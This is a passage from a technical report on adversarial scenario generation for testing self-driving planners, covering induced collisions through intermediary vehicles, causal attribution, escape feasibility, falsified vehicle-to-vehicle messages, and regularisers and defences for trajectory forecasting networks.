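The reruns of the three-car example showed that it meets the first two conditions. The third is less certain because the intermediary braked at 8 m/s² when about 6 would have been enough, and the simulation can't show whether real drivers brake harder than they need to in that situation.

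### Assigning roles before the run

The simplest way to know which vehicle caused a crash is to choose that vehicle beforehand. *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives one "primary adversary" the task of hitting the planner and lets up to two "support vehicles" help without touching it, for example by blocking its way out or pressing it from behind. Given a description of the scene, a language model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 1,500 examples, proposes a type of crash, a primary adversary and the support roles. A separate model generates 32 candidate paths, and KG-ASG selects the ones that suit each role.

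Let $V^*$ be the set of adversarial vehicles and $B^*$ the support vehicles among them. Let $I_j$ be 1 if vehicle $j$ hits the planner and 0 otherwise. KG-ASG rejects any scenario that breaks either of two rules:

$$\sum_{j\in V^*} I_j\le 1,\qquad I_j=0\ \text{ for every } j\in B^*$$

The rules make the results much easier to interpret. When Wang and colleagues allowed three adversarial vehicles without the language model or these rules, the attack succeeded in 93.0% of scenarios, but 43.6% contained multiple collisions. The full method succeeded in 92.6% and produced no multiple collisions. Those rates match those for a planner that only replays its recorded drive. Against three controllers that react, the full method succeeded in 52 to 55% of scenarios after up to five retries.

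However, a rule about contact doesn't establish the cause, because a support vehicle that closes off the planner's escape may be as necessary to the crash as the primary adversary. Wang and colleagues found a "valid primary attack" in 92.2% of scenarios, meaning that the primary adversary hit the planner with no other collision and no road or signal violation. This doesn't show that the primary adversary would have caused the crash alone. A tester could find out by rerunning the scene with the support vehicle driving normally, but Wang and colleagues do not report such reruns.

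Two other generators from 2026 also select a specific vehicle to hit the planner. CCFM, by Li and colleagues, repeatedly scores every combination of vehicle and crash type by distance, geometry and lane layout, and picks the best. It then corrects that vehicle's planned motion so that the predicted contact point, angle and impact speed match the chosen crash type (rear-end, side, cut-in or head-on). The other vehicles follow the traffic model with no adversarial constraint. On nuScenes, the chosen vehicle hit the planner in 46.4% of scenes, and 84.3% of the crashes were of the intended type.

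*CrashDiffuser* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter target, in which the attacker must hit the planner's car on a requested part (front, side or rear) and should avoid hitting anyone else. Every second, a vision-language model uses overhead images of the scene to choose whether the attacker should change speed or turn, and a diffusion model converts that choice into a path. The attacker's first collision was with the planner's car in 50.33% of single attempts, and in 67.98% of scenes at least one of three attempts succeeded. It hit the requested part in 40.05%.

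None of these definitions counts the intermediary route as a success. Suppose the attacker brakes and the car behind it swerves into the planner. In KG-ASG, this crash would not be a valid primary attack, whether the swerving car was a support vehicle or a bystander. CCFM can produce such a crash because its other vehicles react, but its collision rate would not include it. In CrashDiffuser, it would be a failed attempt. The definitions also exclude the luring route when the planner dodges the attacker and hits a third car.

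A clear label also does not mean that the planner was at fault. A planner is often not to blame when its car is hit from behind, and 50.5% of the impacts in CCFM's crashes were on the rear of the planner's car, compared with 18.4% for STRIVE in the same tests.

A small change to KG-ASG's rules would keep their clarity and admit induced collisions (own suggestion):

$$\sum_{j\in V^*} I_j=0,\qquad \sum_{k\notin V^*} I_k=1$$

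Exactly one ordinary vehicle, which the search does not control, must collide with the planner's vehicle, and no adversarial vehicle may touch it. Testers could use this rule to filter scenarios that a generator has already produced, but crashes into fixed obstacles would need a separate rule.

### Following a chain of reactions

When other vehicles can react freely, the tester needs to know which vehicle reacted to which. CCDiff, the method introduced in *Causal Composition Diffusion Model for Closed-loop Traffic Generation* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2024), represents this with a "decision causal graph". The graph has an arrow from vehicle $i$ to vehicle $j$ if the recent motion of $i$ still helps to determine the next action of $j$ once the motion of all the other vehicles is known.

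The CCDiff paper gives an example in which Car 13 turns left across oncoming traffic, Car 7 changes lanes in response, and Car 7 then gets in the way of Car 5. A graph of which cars directly affect which others needs an arrow from Car 13 to Car 7 and another from Car 7 to Car 5, but none from Car 13 to Car 5. In this example, CCDiff identifies the important interactions more precisely than a graph based on distance does.

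In the three-car example (own illustration), the intermediary is 7 metres ahead of the planner and the attacker is at least 17 metres ahead. A tester who looks for causes only within 10 metres of the planner will find the intermediary's hard braking but miss the attacker. To find the attacker, the tester also has to search within 10 metres of the intermediary. Even this fails if a driver reacts to something farther away, such as a car approaching fast from a side road.

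CCDiff gets the arrows in its graph from the traffic model's attention weights, which measure how much the network uses one vehicle's motion when it predicts another's. It first removes pairs that are unlikely to matter, using features such as the time left before the two vehicles would collide. The graph can help narrow the search for a crash's cause, but a large weight doesn't prove that changing the first vehicle's motion would change the second's. Testing that still requires rerunning the simulation with the first vehicle's motion changed.

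CCDiff also uses the graph to rank vehicles by importance. It applies the adversarial guidance to the top-ranked vehicles and lets the rest follow learned driving behaviour. An intermediary low in the ranking would therefore react normally, but one near the top might also receive adversarial guidance and become a second attacker.

*CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to building the rerun into the generator. It starts from a safe scene, picks one vehicle whose behaviour keeps the scene safe, and changes only that vehicle's behaviour. All the other vehicles respond through the traffic model. A resulting crash therefore already passes the first half of the counterfactual test, apart from any randomness in the model.

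Their way of choosing the vehicle favours direct collisions, though. For two vehicles in the same lane, the danger score is roughly

$$s=\frac{v_{close}}{d_{min}}$$

where $v_{close}$ is the speed at which the planner and the other vehicle approach each other and $d_{min}$ is the smallest distance between them. If the planner in the three-car example were closing on both cars at 2 m/s, the intermediary would score about 0.29 and the attacker at most 0.12, using the initial gaps. CounterScene would therefore alter the intermediary. It would then guide that car towards the planner, because its objective rewards the two for arriving at the same place at the same time. A version for induced collisions would score a vehicle by how much its behaviour affects the planner's safety through others.

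### Why crash totals mislead

Comparing crash totals with and without an attack, instead of tracing individual crashes, can give badly misleading results, as an experiment on messages between vehicles shows. Connected cars can broadcast their position, speed and heading, and a malicious car can broadcast false values. In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) simulated an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles. In each attack run, 374 vehicles were attackers, and another 150 adjusted their speed in response to the messages they received.

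The paper calls a collision "attack-associated" if at least one of the cars was following a speed command based on a falsified message at the moment of impact. The table gives the results for some of the runs.

| Falsified information | Collisions | Change | Attack-associated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | – | 0 |
| Speed | 105 | +39 | 17 |
| Heading and rate of turn | 75 | +9 | 0 |
| Identity, including non-existent vehicles | 76 | +10 | 7 |
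| Acceleration | 62 | −4 | 3 |
| All nine groups of attacks combined | 66 | 0 | 7 |

There were 66 collisions in the run with the combined attack, the same number as in the run without attacks. In seven of the collisions under attack, a car was acting on false information. The other 59 are fewer than the 66 without attacks, so the changes in traffic probably also prevented some crashes. Near-misses, in which two vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding, rose from 794 to 859.

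The attack-associated count, by contrast, can miss crashes that an attack caused indirectly. With falsified speeds, collisions rose by 39, but only 17 collisions were attack-associated. The other 88 were still 22 more than in the run without attacks. Some of these may be knock-on crashes, in which neither car was acting on a false message but one was reacting to a car that had.

Gaber and colleagues recorded a reaction of this kind in the combined run. A stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating at 1.9 m/s². Vehicle A accepted the message and started moving, then broadcast its own movement accurately. About a second after the false report, vehicle B received A's message and accelerated from rest. If B had then hit a third car that had received no false messages, the crash would not have counted as attack-associated, even though the attack had set B in motion.

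Part of the variation is probably chance. Nine extra collisions followed falsified headings, but none was attack-associated. The experiment used a single traffic scenario with fixed random seeds, and Gaber and colleagues warn that association does not prove causation. They also switched off the simulator's safe-following check for vehicles acting on a command, so the absolute numbers are weak evidence about real roads.

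Attackers that brake or swerve could also prevent some crashes while causing others. If an attack induces ten crashes and prevents ten others, the total doesn't change. Testers can detect both effects by comparing runs with and without the attack and noting which collisions appear and which disappear. The runs should start from the same scene and stay short, because after an hour small differences will have spread through the traffic and no crash in one run will have a clear counterpart in the other.

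### Whether the planner had an escape

Whether a crash was avoidable depends on whether the planner's time to react is counted from when the attacker brakes or from when the intermediary does. In the three-car example, if the planner's car can brake at up to 8 m/s², it avoids the crash by starting to brake no later than 0.65 seconds after the attacker does, which is 0.35 seconds after the intermediary starts (own arithmetic). If it can brake at only 6 m/s², it has to start within 0.23 seconds of the attacker, before the intermediary has begun to slow.

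With the weaker brakes, a planner that tracks only the car ahead cannot avoid the crash by braking once that car slows. One that also tracks the attacker has 0.23 seconds to react, which is probably too short. But if the test counts the planner's actions from a minute earlier, either planner can avoid the crash by dropping back. A tester therefore has to state the moment from which the crash must be avoidable and what information the planner could have at that moment. STRIVE's solution stage, for instance, plans with information about the whole future.

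While generating the attack, *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the planner can escape. Twice a second, it chooses the attacker's next acceleration and rate of turn from a 63 by 63 grid of combinations, called tokens. The attacker may use only the 20 tokens that a traffic model rates most likely. Among these, SaFeR prefers the one that brings the attacker closest to the planner, provided that the planner can still escape.

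To define "can still get away", they give each moment a score $h$. It is −1 if attacker and planner are more than 0.3 metres apart, and 16 otherwise. The value of a situation $s$ is

$$V^*(s)=\min_{\pi}\,\max_{t}\,h(s_t)$$

where $\pi$ is any way the planner might drive from now on. The maximum finds the worst moment of a drive, and the minimum picks the drive whose worst moment is least bad. If $V^*$ is negative, at least one drive avoids the attacker throughout. All such situations together form the "largest feasible region". If a token would take the planner out of this region, SaFeR adds a penalty large enough to rank it below every token that would not.

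Computing $V^*$ exactly would mean trying every possible drive, so Cui and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate it from 300,000 simulated interactions. They then tested the generated scenarios in two stages. In the first, the ego vehicle replays its recorded drive, and the collision rate is the share of scenarios in which the attacker hits it. In the second, a learned planner called DiffusionPlanner drives the ego vehicle, and the solution rate measures how often it avoids the crash. The results below are for the Waymo data. The last column compares the attacker's speeds with recorded ones, and lower values mean a closer match.

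| Version of SaFeR | Collision rate | Solution rate | Difference from recorded speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, 20 tokens | 0.761 | 0.865 | 0.161 |
| Without the feasibility constraint | 0.827 | 0.527 | 0.187 |
| 10 tokens | 0.203 | 0.901 | 0.153 |
| 100 tokens | 0.805 | 0.801 | 0.517 |

The constraint lowered the collision rate by about 7 percentage points and raised the solution rate by 34 points. On nuPlan, the full method had a collision rate of 0.757 and a solution rate of 0.801. Without such a check, then, a large share of adversarial scenarios may be unsolvable for a capable planner.

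The solution rate is an imperfect measure of whether a crash was avoidable. DiffusionPlanner may fail in a scenario that another planner would survive, so some unsolved scenarios are probably solvable. The rate may also make the method look somewhat better than it is, because DiffusionPlanner drove in a third of the interactions used to train the network. Harmless scenarios are also easy to solve, as the 10-token version suggests, so they can raise the rate.

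For induced collisions there is a more serious gap. The score $h$ depends only on the distance between planner and attacker. If the planner can avoid the attacker only by swerving into a third car, $V^*$ is negative and SaFeR treats the situation as safe. An intermediary could ram the planner without affecting $h$ at all. The repair is easy to write down (own suggestion). The score should use the distance to whatever is nearest:

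$$h(s_t)=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if } \min_k d(\text{planner},k)>0.3\\ 16 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $k$ runs over all other vehicles and obstacles. It would be harder to train. The network would have to take in every nearby vehicle instead of one, and it would need examples in which third vehicles respond to the planner's escape. A gap in the next lane may close, or open further, as the planner moves towards it.

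Testers without such a network can compare different planners in the same scenes. CCFM's attacker hit a simple car-following planner in 51.6% of scenes but a stronger one, PDM, in only 36.1%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that better planning avoids some of the crashes, but acknowledge that they do not separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones. If at least one planner gets through a scene without crashing, the crash was avoidable, but if they all crash, testers still can't tell whether it was.

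### Whether the intermediary behaved like a driver

An intermediary vehicle that the search controls may crash on purpose. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in games where the players' interests overlap. It uses the term "self-sabotage" for cases where an adversarial objective leads a player to act against its own interest in the underlying game.

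In the simplest example, two players share a reward. The player under test, the victim, chooses between actions A and B. The adversary's options include E, which makes both players lose a point whatever the victim does. An adversary that aims to minimise the victim's reward always plays E, and the victim learns nothing because A and B turn out equally bad.

Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the adversary to be rational, meaning that its behaviour must be the best reply to something the other player might do. Action E is never a best reply, so it is ruled out. If the victim always plays A, the adversary can still lower the victim's reward by playing another action, D, which is the best reply to B. The victim can then improve by playing B more often. It ends up playing A and B half the time each, which guarantees it an average reward of 0.5 against any rational partner.

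To impose this rule on neural networks, Lauffer and colleagues give each adversary a training partner called a manipulator. The adversary learns only to maximise its own reward when playing with its manipulator, and the manipulator plays in ways that teach the adversary habits that later hurt the victim. All the harm therefore comes from habits that made sense with some partner. The researchers report that the method prevents self-sabotage in tests on cooperative and mixed-interest games.

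In traffic, an intermediary plays action E when it swerves into the planner despite having a clear road ahead. The swerve damages the intermediary's own car, and the planner may not be able to learn anything from the collision. An intermediary that brakes hard because the attacker has braked is protecting itself, even if the planner then runs into it.

Taken literally, the rationality rule is too weak for traffic (own analysis). A driving policy's reward doesn't depend on how it would behave in situations that never arise with a given partner. An intermediary that drives perfectly behind a steady car, but swerves across two lanes whenever the car ahead brakes hard, would still be a best reply to a lead car that never brakes hard. Lauffer and colleagues address a related problem by mixing in some practice with the partners that the adversary will actually meet. For driving, that practice should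 include emergencies like the one in the test.

The opposite mistake is to demand too much rationality. In the three-car example, a perfectly rational intermediary would brake at about 6 m/s² and no one would crash. A frightened driver might well brake at 8 m/s² and get hit from behind. A tester who allowed only the best possible reaction would exclude this crash, although it could plausibly happen on a road. Requiring rational reactions is useful for excluding sabotage, but realism has to be judged by how drivers actually behave.

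There is little evidence on how closely traffic models match drivers in near-crashes. Most realism scores come from ordinary traffic. Cui and colleagues compared five traffic models, and the one in SaFeR scored highest on Waymo's combined measure of realistic motion, interaction and road use, at 0.773. It also scored highest on nuPlan, which they did not use to train it, but its score there was 0.676. A model could do well on such tests and still react unrealistically to a car that stops suddenly in front of it, because the recordings rarely include such stops.

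A model's design can also rule out emergency reactions. SaFeR's tokens cover accelerations from −5 to 5 m/s², so no vehicle it controls can brake at 8 m/s², as the intermediary does in the three-car example. A tester using such a model would never see the planner hit a car that had made a full emergency stop.

Some of CCFM's results bear more directly on the question because they describe the bystanders in scenes under attack. Li and colleagues found that 2.3% of the reactive vehicles left the road with the traffic model alone, 5.4% with CCFM's attacker in the scene, and 11.4% in longer runs of 20 seconds. Some of these vehicles may have sensibly driven onto the verge to avoid a crash, but it is at least as likely that the attack put them in situations unlike anything in the training data and the model failed to keep them on the road. Earlier, ReactSim-Bench found that learned vehicles were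 often at fault in collisions with an ego vehicle that got in their way.

These measurements do not compare the models with human drivers in real near-crashes, so a tester can't assume that any one simulated reaction is realistic and is safer trying several. Suppose drivers in the intermediary's position braked at rates spread evenly between 5 and 9 m/s² (an invented range). From the earlier thresholds, the planner would hit the intermediary in about 60% of cases, no one would crash in about 30%, and the intermediary would hit the attacker in the remaining 10%. A crash that occurs in 60% of plausible reactions deserves more attention than one that occurs only if the driver reacts in one unusual way.

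### The case for implausible crashes

Some engineers would not want to discard a crash just because the intermediary drove oddly. Software testers deliberately feed programs nonsense, since a sound program should cope with any input. Vehicles also behave oddly on real roads now and then, such as when a tyre bursts or a driver has a seizure. An unlikely scene can also reveal a real defect. In the 2020 highway experiment, the attack showed that the planner treated being hit from behind and running into the car ahead as equally bad. The planner's developers would want to know this however the attacker drove.

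The objection is right about some crashes. A crash is evidence about the planner if the planner could have avoided it, even if the intermediary behaved absurdly. If the planner had no escape, the crash is like action E, and training on it can teach the planner nothing except perhaps to stay away from other cars.

Even if the planner could have avoided a crash, making it more cautious may not be worthwhile. Suppose an intermediary in a faulty simulation brakes at 12 m/s², harder than ordinary tyres allow. To be safe behind it at 20 m/s, the planner in the three-car example would need an RSS distance of 26.7 metres instead of 18.3 (own arithmetic). Because real cars don't brake this hard, a planner that kept the larger gap everywhere would use more road and encourage other cars to cut in without preventing any real crashes of this kind.

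An implausible crash is therefore worth investigating rather than discarding. The tester can make the intermediary's behaviour more ordinary step by step and check whether the crash still happens. SaFeR's results give some reason to expect that many crashes will. When Cui and colleagues allowed the attacker 100 tokens instead of 20, its speeds became far less realistic, but the collision rate rose only from 0.761 to 0.805, so most of those collisions did not need improbable driving. However, these were direct collisions. Induced collisions may depend more on unusual reactions, because the intermediary has to turn the attacker's move into a threat to the planner.

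## Regularisers that limit a planner's sensitivity to other vehicles

A small movement by an attacker can cause a crash if the planner responds with a large one. Developers can make the planner less sensitive by training it with a regulariser that penalises changes in its output when its input changes slightly. STRIVE also penalises unlikely motion and collisions, but those penalties constrain the simulated traffic rather than the planner. The regulariser should help when the planner reacts to a nonexistent danger, but it can do harm when the danger is real.

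### The penalty and the search inside it

Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, developed a method called ERNIE for groups of agents that learn together. For an observation $o$ and a policy $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable weights $\theta$, the penalty is

$$R(o;\theta)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} D\big(\pi_\theta(o+\delta),\,\pi_\theta(o)\big)$$

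Here $\delta$ is a change to the observation, $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed, and $D$ measures the difference between two outputs. Training then minimises

$$L(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(o;\theta)\big]$$

where $L$ is the ordinary training loss and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

Finding the worst change exactly is impractical for a neural network, so an inner search approximates it. The search starts from a small change and repeatedly steps in the direction that increases the difference fastest:

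$$\delta \leftarrow \delta+\eta\,\nabla_\delta D\big(\pi_\theta(o+\delta),\,\pi_\theta(o)\big)$$

with $\eta$ as the step size. If $\delta$ grows beyond $\varepsilon$, the search pulls it back to the limit. After a few steps, training adjusts the weights to shrink the difference that the search found. Each adjustment also alters which change is worst, and Bukharin and colleagues found that this could make training unstable. Their remedy is to include in each weight update an estimate of how the search will respond to it.

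The penalty aims at a low Lipschitz bound. A function $f$ has a Lipschitz bound $L_f$ if

$$\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert\le L_f\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for every pair of inputs. With a bound of 2, moving the input by 0.5 metres moves the output by at most 1 metre. Training with the penalty doesn't guarantee such a bound, because it covers only the observations that came up in training, changes no larger than $\varepsilon$, and the worst changes that the search happened to find.

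Bukharin and colleagues prove that if a policy does have a bound $L_\pi$ and its observations are never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, its expected total reward changes by at most

$$\frac{2L_\pi\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which each step's reward counts for less than the one before. This guarantee is weak in practice (own arithmetic). With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the total can never change by more than 200, so the theorem adds something only if $L_\pi\varepsilon$ is below 0.01.

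A bigger limitation for induced collisions is that the theorem covers errors in what the policy observes while the world stays the same, whereas an intermediary vehicle that swerves has actually moved. Li and colleagues, who trained one robot to mislead the rest of its team, also consider direct attacks on observations impractical in driving, because an attacker can hardly alter another car's camera images at will and can only change its own driving.

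ERNIE has a second penalty that comes closer to this case. It limits how much the estimated future reward $Q$ changes when a few agents act differently:

$$R^A(s,a)=\max_{a'}\big[Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')\big]^2$$

where $s$ is the situation, $a$ lists everyone's actions, and $a'$ differs from $a$ for at most $K$ agents. Bukharin and colleagues found that $K=1$ was enough to make the group more robust.

They tested both penalties on four traffic lights that had learned to shorten journeys through a two-by-two grid of streets. When they changed the cars' speed, the traffic flow or the street layout, the lights trained with ERNIE kept a steadier reward than those trained without it. The version with the second penalty also kept a higher reward when an adversary changed a randomly chosen light's action 3% or 5% of the time. However, the agents were lights rather than cars, and they were scored on short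 journeys, so the results don't cover crashes. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later retested ERNIE under newer attacks, scored by win rate, and reports that its own defence does better.

### How sensitivities multiply (own arithmetic)

Suppose the planner's car is 2 metres wide and in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, with 0.75 metres on each side. An attacker drifts 0.5 metres sideways, the intermediary moves three times as far, 1.5 metres, and the planner shifts its path by twice the intermediary's movement, 3 metres. This puts the car entirely in the next lane. If training cuts the planner's factor from 2 to 0.5, the path shifts by only 0.75 metres and the car barely stays in its lane.

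The planner may also respond to the attacker directly. If $L_I$ is the intermediary's sensitivity to the attacker, $L_P$ the planner's sensitivity to the intermediary, and $L_A$ the planner's sensitivity to the attacker, then

$$\lVert\Delta_{plan}\rVert\le (L_P L_I+L_A)\,\lVert\Delta_{attacker}\rVert$$

The example sets $L_A$ to zero. With $L_A=1$, the shift could grow by another 0.5 metres.

The planner's designer can reduce $L_P$ and $L_A$, but not $L_I$, which depends on another driver. If that driver's factor were 12 instead of 3, even the less sensitive planner would shift by 3 metres. Some reactions have no finite factor. The intermediary may ignore the attacker's drift up to a certain point and then change lanes, so a difference of a few centimetres in the attacker's path moves the intermediary by a whole lane.

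To protect against attacks through an intermediary, $\varepsilon$ has to be as large as other drivers' reactions, which may be several times larger than the attacker's movement. If $\varepsilon$ were 1 metre, the penalty would cover the attacker's drift in the example but not the intermediary's 1.5-metre response.

### When the planner should respond more

In the three-car example, the planner crashes because it brakes at 6 m/s² when it needs more than about 7.1. If a regulariser weakened its braking to 4 m/s², it would hit the intermediary sooner, after about 2.0 seconds instead of 2.4, and at a higher closing speed, 7.6 m/s instead of 5.5 (own arithmetic). To avoid the crash while braking at 4 m/s², it would have to follow at 29 metres rather than 12.4. A planner that reacts weakly to other vehicles can still be safe if it keeps a long gap, but the regulariser's penalty does not encourage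 this.

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that smoothness breaks down at a crash, where the reward drops abruptly. They argue that a smooth policy is still a good choice almost everywhere, because such states are a tiny fraction of all possible ones. This is reasonable for average performance, but an adversarial test looks for those rare states.

They suggest that future versions could adjust $\lambda$ to the situation. For driving, one way (this report's suggestion, not theirs) would be to apply the penalty in full while the planner's gap exceeds the RSS safe distance and switch it off below that distance. In the three-car example, the gap was 7 metres and the safe distance was 18.3 metres, so the penalty would have been off and would not have weakened the planner's braking.

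The penalty is better suited to preventing false alarms. If a car drifts slightly within its lane and the planner brakes hard because it wrongly predicts a cut-in, a following car may hit the planner's vehicle. A planner less sensitive to the drift would have driven on safely.

### AdvDO: small movements that mislead the forecast

*AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) attacks the part of a planner that forecasts where other vehicles will go. The attacker follows a slightly altered path, which makes the forecasting network mispredict the movements of the attacker, other vehicles, or both. In the paper's opening example, the attacker's movement changes the forecast for another car from a right turn to a left turn, and the planner's vehicle crashes.

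A crash with that other car would be an induced collision on the luring route, because only the planner's prediction of the car's behaviour has changed.

The AdvDO attack first reconstructs a detailed path that a real car could drive through the positions recorded in nuScenes. This is necessary because the recorded positions are half a second apart, too far to tell reliably how sharply a car was turning or accelerating. The attack then uses full access to the forecasting network to adjust the path's acceleration and curvature so that the forecasts are as wrong as possible. Penalties keep the altered path physically plausible, clear of other vehicles and within about 1 metre of the original. Five licensed drivers looked at 50 of the altered paths and on average judged 2.2 of them to break traffic rules.

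Under attack, the average error of a forecasting network called AgentFormer rose from 1.83 to 3.39 metres. Most of the increase came from forecasts of the attacker itself. The average error for the other vehicles was 2.03 metres, not far above the ordinary figure, so it seems considerably harder to mislead the planner about a third car than about the attacker.

Cao and colleagues also fed the forecasts to two planners and ran them in 150 scenes under attack. One planner followed rules and kept to the middle of its lane. The other used model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises the next few seconds of driving.

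| Planner | Collisions, one six-second plan | Off road, one six-second plan | Collisions, replanning every 0.5 s | Off road, replanning every 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 26 | – | 12 | – |
| MPC | 10 | 43 | 7 | 23 |

Replanning prevented many of the failures, presumably because the planner could correct a bad forecast half a second later. By design, the rule-based planner could not leave the road, but it also could not dodge oncoming cars.

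The results do not include the same planners without an attack, so some of these failures may have happened anyway. They also don't show what the planner hit. Nothing in the attack steers the attacker towards the planner, so a good share of the collisions could be induced, but Cao and colleagues did not count induced collisions separately. In one of their examples, a false forecast makes the planner stop and a rear-end collision follows, but that collision may be an artefact of the replayed traffic.

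The first defence was to train AgentFormer on attacked paths. This cut the share of forecasts that missed the true path under attack from 44.0% to 36.4%, but raised the share without an attack from 28.2% to 35.1%. After this training, the network missed the true path almost as often without an attack as under one.

### RobustTraj: a defence that keeps more of the accuracy

Much the same team addressed this loss of accuracy in a second paper. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, also tackle a separate problem with training on attacked paths, which is randomness inside the forecasting network. AgentFormer draws a random latent vector for each forecast, which makes the gradient noisy and the inner search ineffective. Their method, RobustTraj, uses the most likely latent vector during the search instead. With $X$ for the past paths, $Y$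 for the true future ones and $\delta$ for the change that the search finds, it then minimises

$$L_{total}(X+\delta,\,Y)+L_{clean}(X,\,Y)+\beta\,\lVert f(X+\delta)-f(X)\rVert$$

where $f$ is the network's internal summary of the past paths. The first term rewards correct forecasts from altered paths, the second rewards correct forecasts from unaltered ones, and the third is a sensitivity penalty. RobustTraj also adds generated training paths that shift vehicles forwards, backwards or sideways within their lanes.

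Because of the first term, RobustTraj has to forecast the right future as well as give the same output for similar inputs. A network trained with only a smoothness penalty could succeed by ignoring other vehicles.

For AgentFormer, a 1-metre attack raised the average error from 1.86 to 8.57 metres after ordinary training, and from 1.95 to 2.86 metres after RobustTraj. Each metre of change therefore added about 6.7 metres of error with ordinary training and 0.9 metres with RobustTraj (own arithmetic). With the defence, the forecasting stage slightly damped disturbances instead of amplifying them.

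This attack shifts each past position freely within its limit, so part of that gain is protection against movements that real cars may not be able to make. Against an earlier, more constrained attack, the error after ordinary training was only 3.34 metres, compared with 2.21 metres after RobustTraj. Cao and colleagues set the limit at 1 metre as the most a car can deviate without entering another lane, so an intermediary that changes lanes moves further than anything the defence was trained on.

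They tested the parts of the method on a smaller version of AgentFormer. The table gives average errors in metres for a 1-metre attack.

| Training | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.05 | 11.53 |
| Attacked paths, search with random draws | 2.78 | 9.20 |
| Attacked paths, search without random draws | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| The same, with the sensitivity penalty | 2.31 | 4.28 |
| The same, with unaltered paths as well | 2.19 | 3.83 |
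| Full method, with generated paths | 2.11 | 3.82 |

The better search accounts for most of the improvement under attack. The sensitivity penalty lowered the error under attack by only 0.07 metres, but it lowered the error without an attack by 0.24 metres. When Cao and colleagues made the penalty heavier by raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 10 in tests with a 0.5-metre attack, the error under attack stayed almost the same (3.76 and 3.79 metres) and the error without an attack rose from 2.29 to 2.57 metres. This is evidence against relying on the penalty alone, at least for forecasting.

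With an MPC planner that replanned as it drove, the ordinary version of AgentFormer led to ten collisions under attack, and the RobustTraj version led to none. Ten cases are few, and even if they were a random sample of such attacks, no failures in ten would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26% (own arithmetic). The other vehicles again followed their recorded paths, and Cao and colleagues did not report how many of the ten collisions were with a vehicle other than the attacker.

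### Ignoring vehicles that don't matter

A planner could also resist this kind of attack by ignoring vehicles that are irrelevant to the forecast. In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) offer evidence that current networks are bad at this, which they see as an explanation for the fragility that AdvDO exposed. They measured each surrounding vehicle's contribution by its Shapley value, the average change in accuracy when the vehicle is added to the scene, taken over all orders in which the vehicles could be added.

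Information about many of the surrounding vehicles made the forecasts worse. One network, QEANet, had an average error of 1.203 metres with all the surrounding vehicles, 1.317 with none, and 1.106 with only those that helped. The network also did not learn consistently which vehicles to use, since the helpful ones differed among five copies trained from different random starting points almost as much as they would by chance.

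Jost and colleagues then added an information bottleneck, which penalises the amount of information about surrounding vehicles that reaches the forecast. They tested two networks, MTR and EDA, by removing vehicles that people had labelled as relevant or irrelevant and measuring how much the forecast error changed.

| Network | Relevant vehicles removed | Irrelevant vehicles removed |
|---|---|---|
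| MTR | 61.7% | 12.7% |
| MTR with bottleneck | 58.1% | 11.6% |
| EDA | 72.7% | 17.0% |
| EDA with bottleneck | 65.6% | 14.8% |

The bottleneck reduced sensitivity to both relevant and irrelevant vehicles. For a planner, only the reduced sensitivity to irrelevant vehicles is clearly desirable, since a relevant one may be the intermediary braking just ahead. However, removing a car is a crude test of how a network would respond if the car braked. Both networks' ordinary forecasts also improved slightly with the bottleneck. Jost and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck does not teach a network to tell relevant vehicles from irrelevant ones. They did not connect the forecasts to a planner, so they have no crash results.

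*Curb Your Attention* (2024) tries to make that distinction explicitly. A separate network infers which vehicles influence which, and the forecasting network then gives less attention to the rest. According to Jost and colleagues, a penalty keeps the number of inferred links small. This work also concerns forecasts rather than crashes.

Relevance is harder to define when the attacker acts through an intermediary (own analysis). In the three-car example, the attacker's braking is the only early sign that the car between it and the planner is about to brake. A network might still reasonably treat the attacker as irrelevant to the planner, because the attacker affects the planner only through that middle car. A relevance penalty is safe here only if the network still uses the attacker to forecast the middle car's motion; otherwise the planner loses its early warning.

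### Staying close to human driving

Another kind of regulariser compares the planner with a human driver in the same situation, rather than with itself in a slightly different one. Researchers have combined it with self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the vehicles and learn together. Self-play alone can produce driving that works among the copies but is dangerous around people. Human-Regularized PPO (2024) countered this with a small amount of recorded human driving, while *SPACeR* (2025) used a large traffic model as the human reference.

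Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how little human data is enough. They first trained a network $\tau$ to imitate recorded drivers, then trained the driving policy $\pi_\theta$ by self-play on the loss

$$L_{PPO}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{KL}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\big)\Big]$$

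$L_{PPO}$ is the loss of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, based here on a reward for reaching the destination and a penalty for crashing or leaving the road. The second term grows when the policy gives low probability to actions the imitating network would take.

This penalty suits real hazards better than a smoothness penalty. If human drivers brake hard when the car ahead does, the policy can do the same without being penalised. The penalty is probably weaker in emergencies, where the imitating network may be a poor guide because half an hour of ordinary driving contains few of them.

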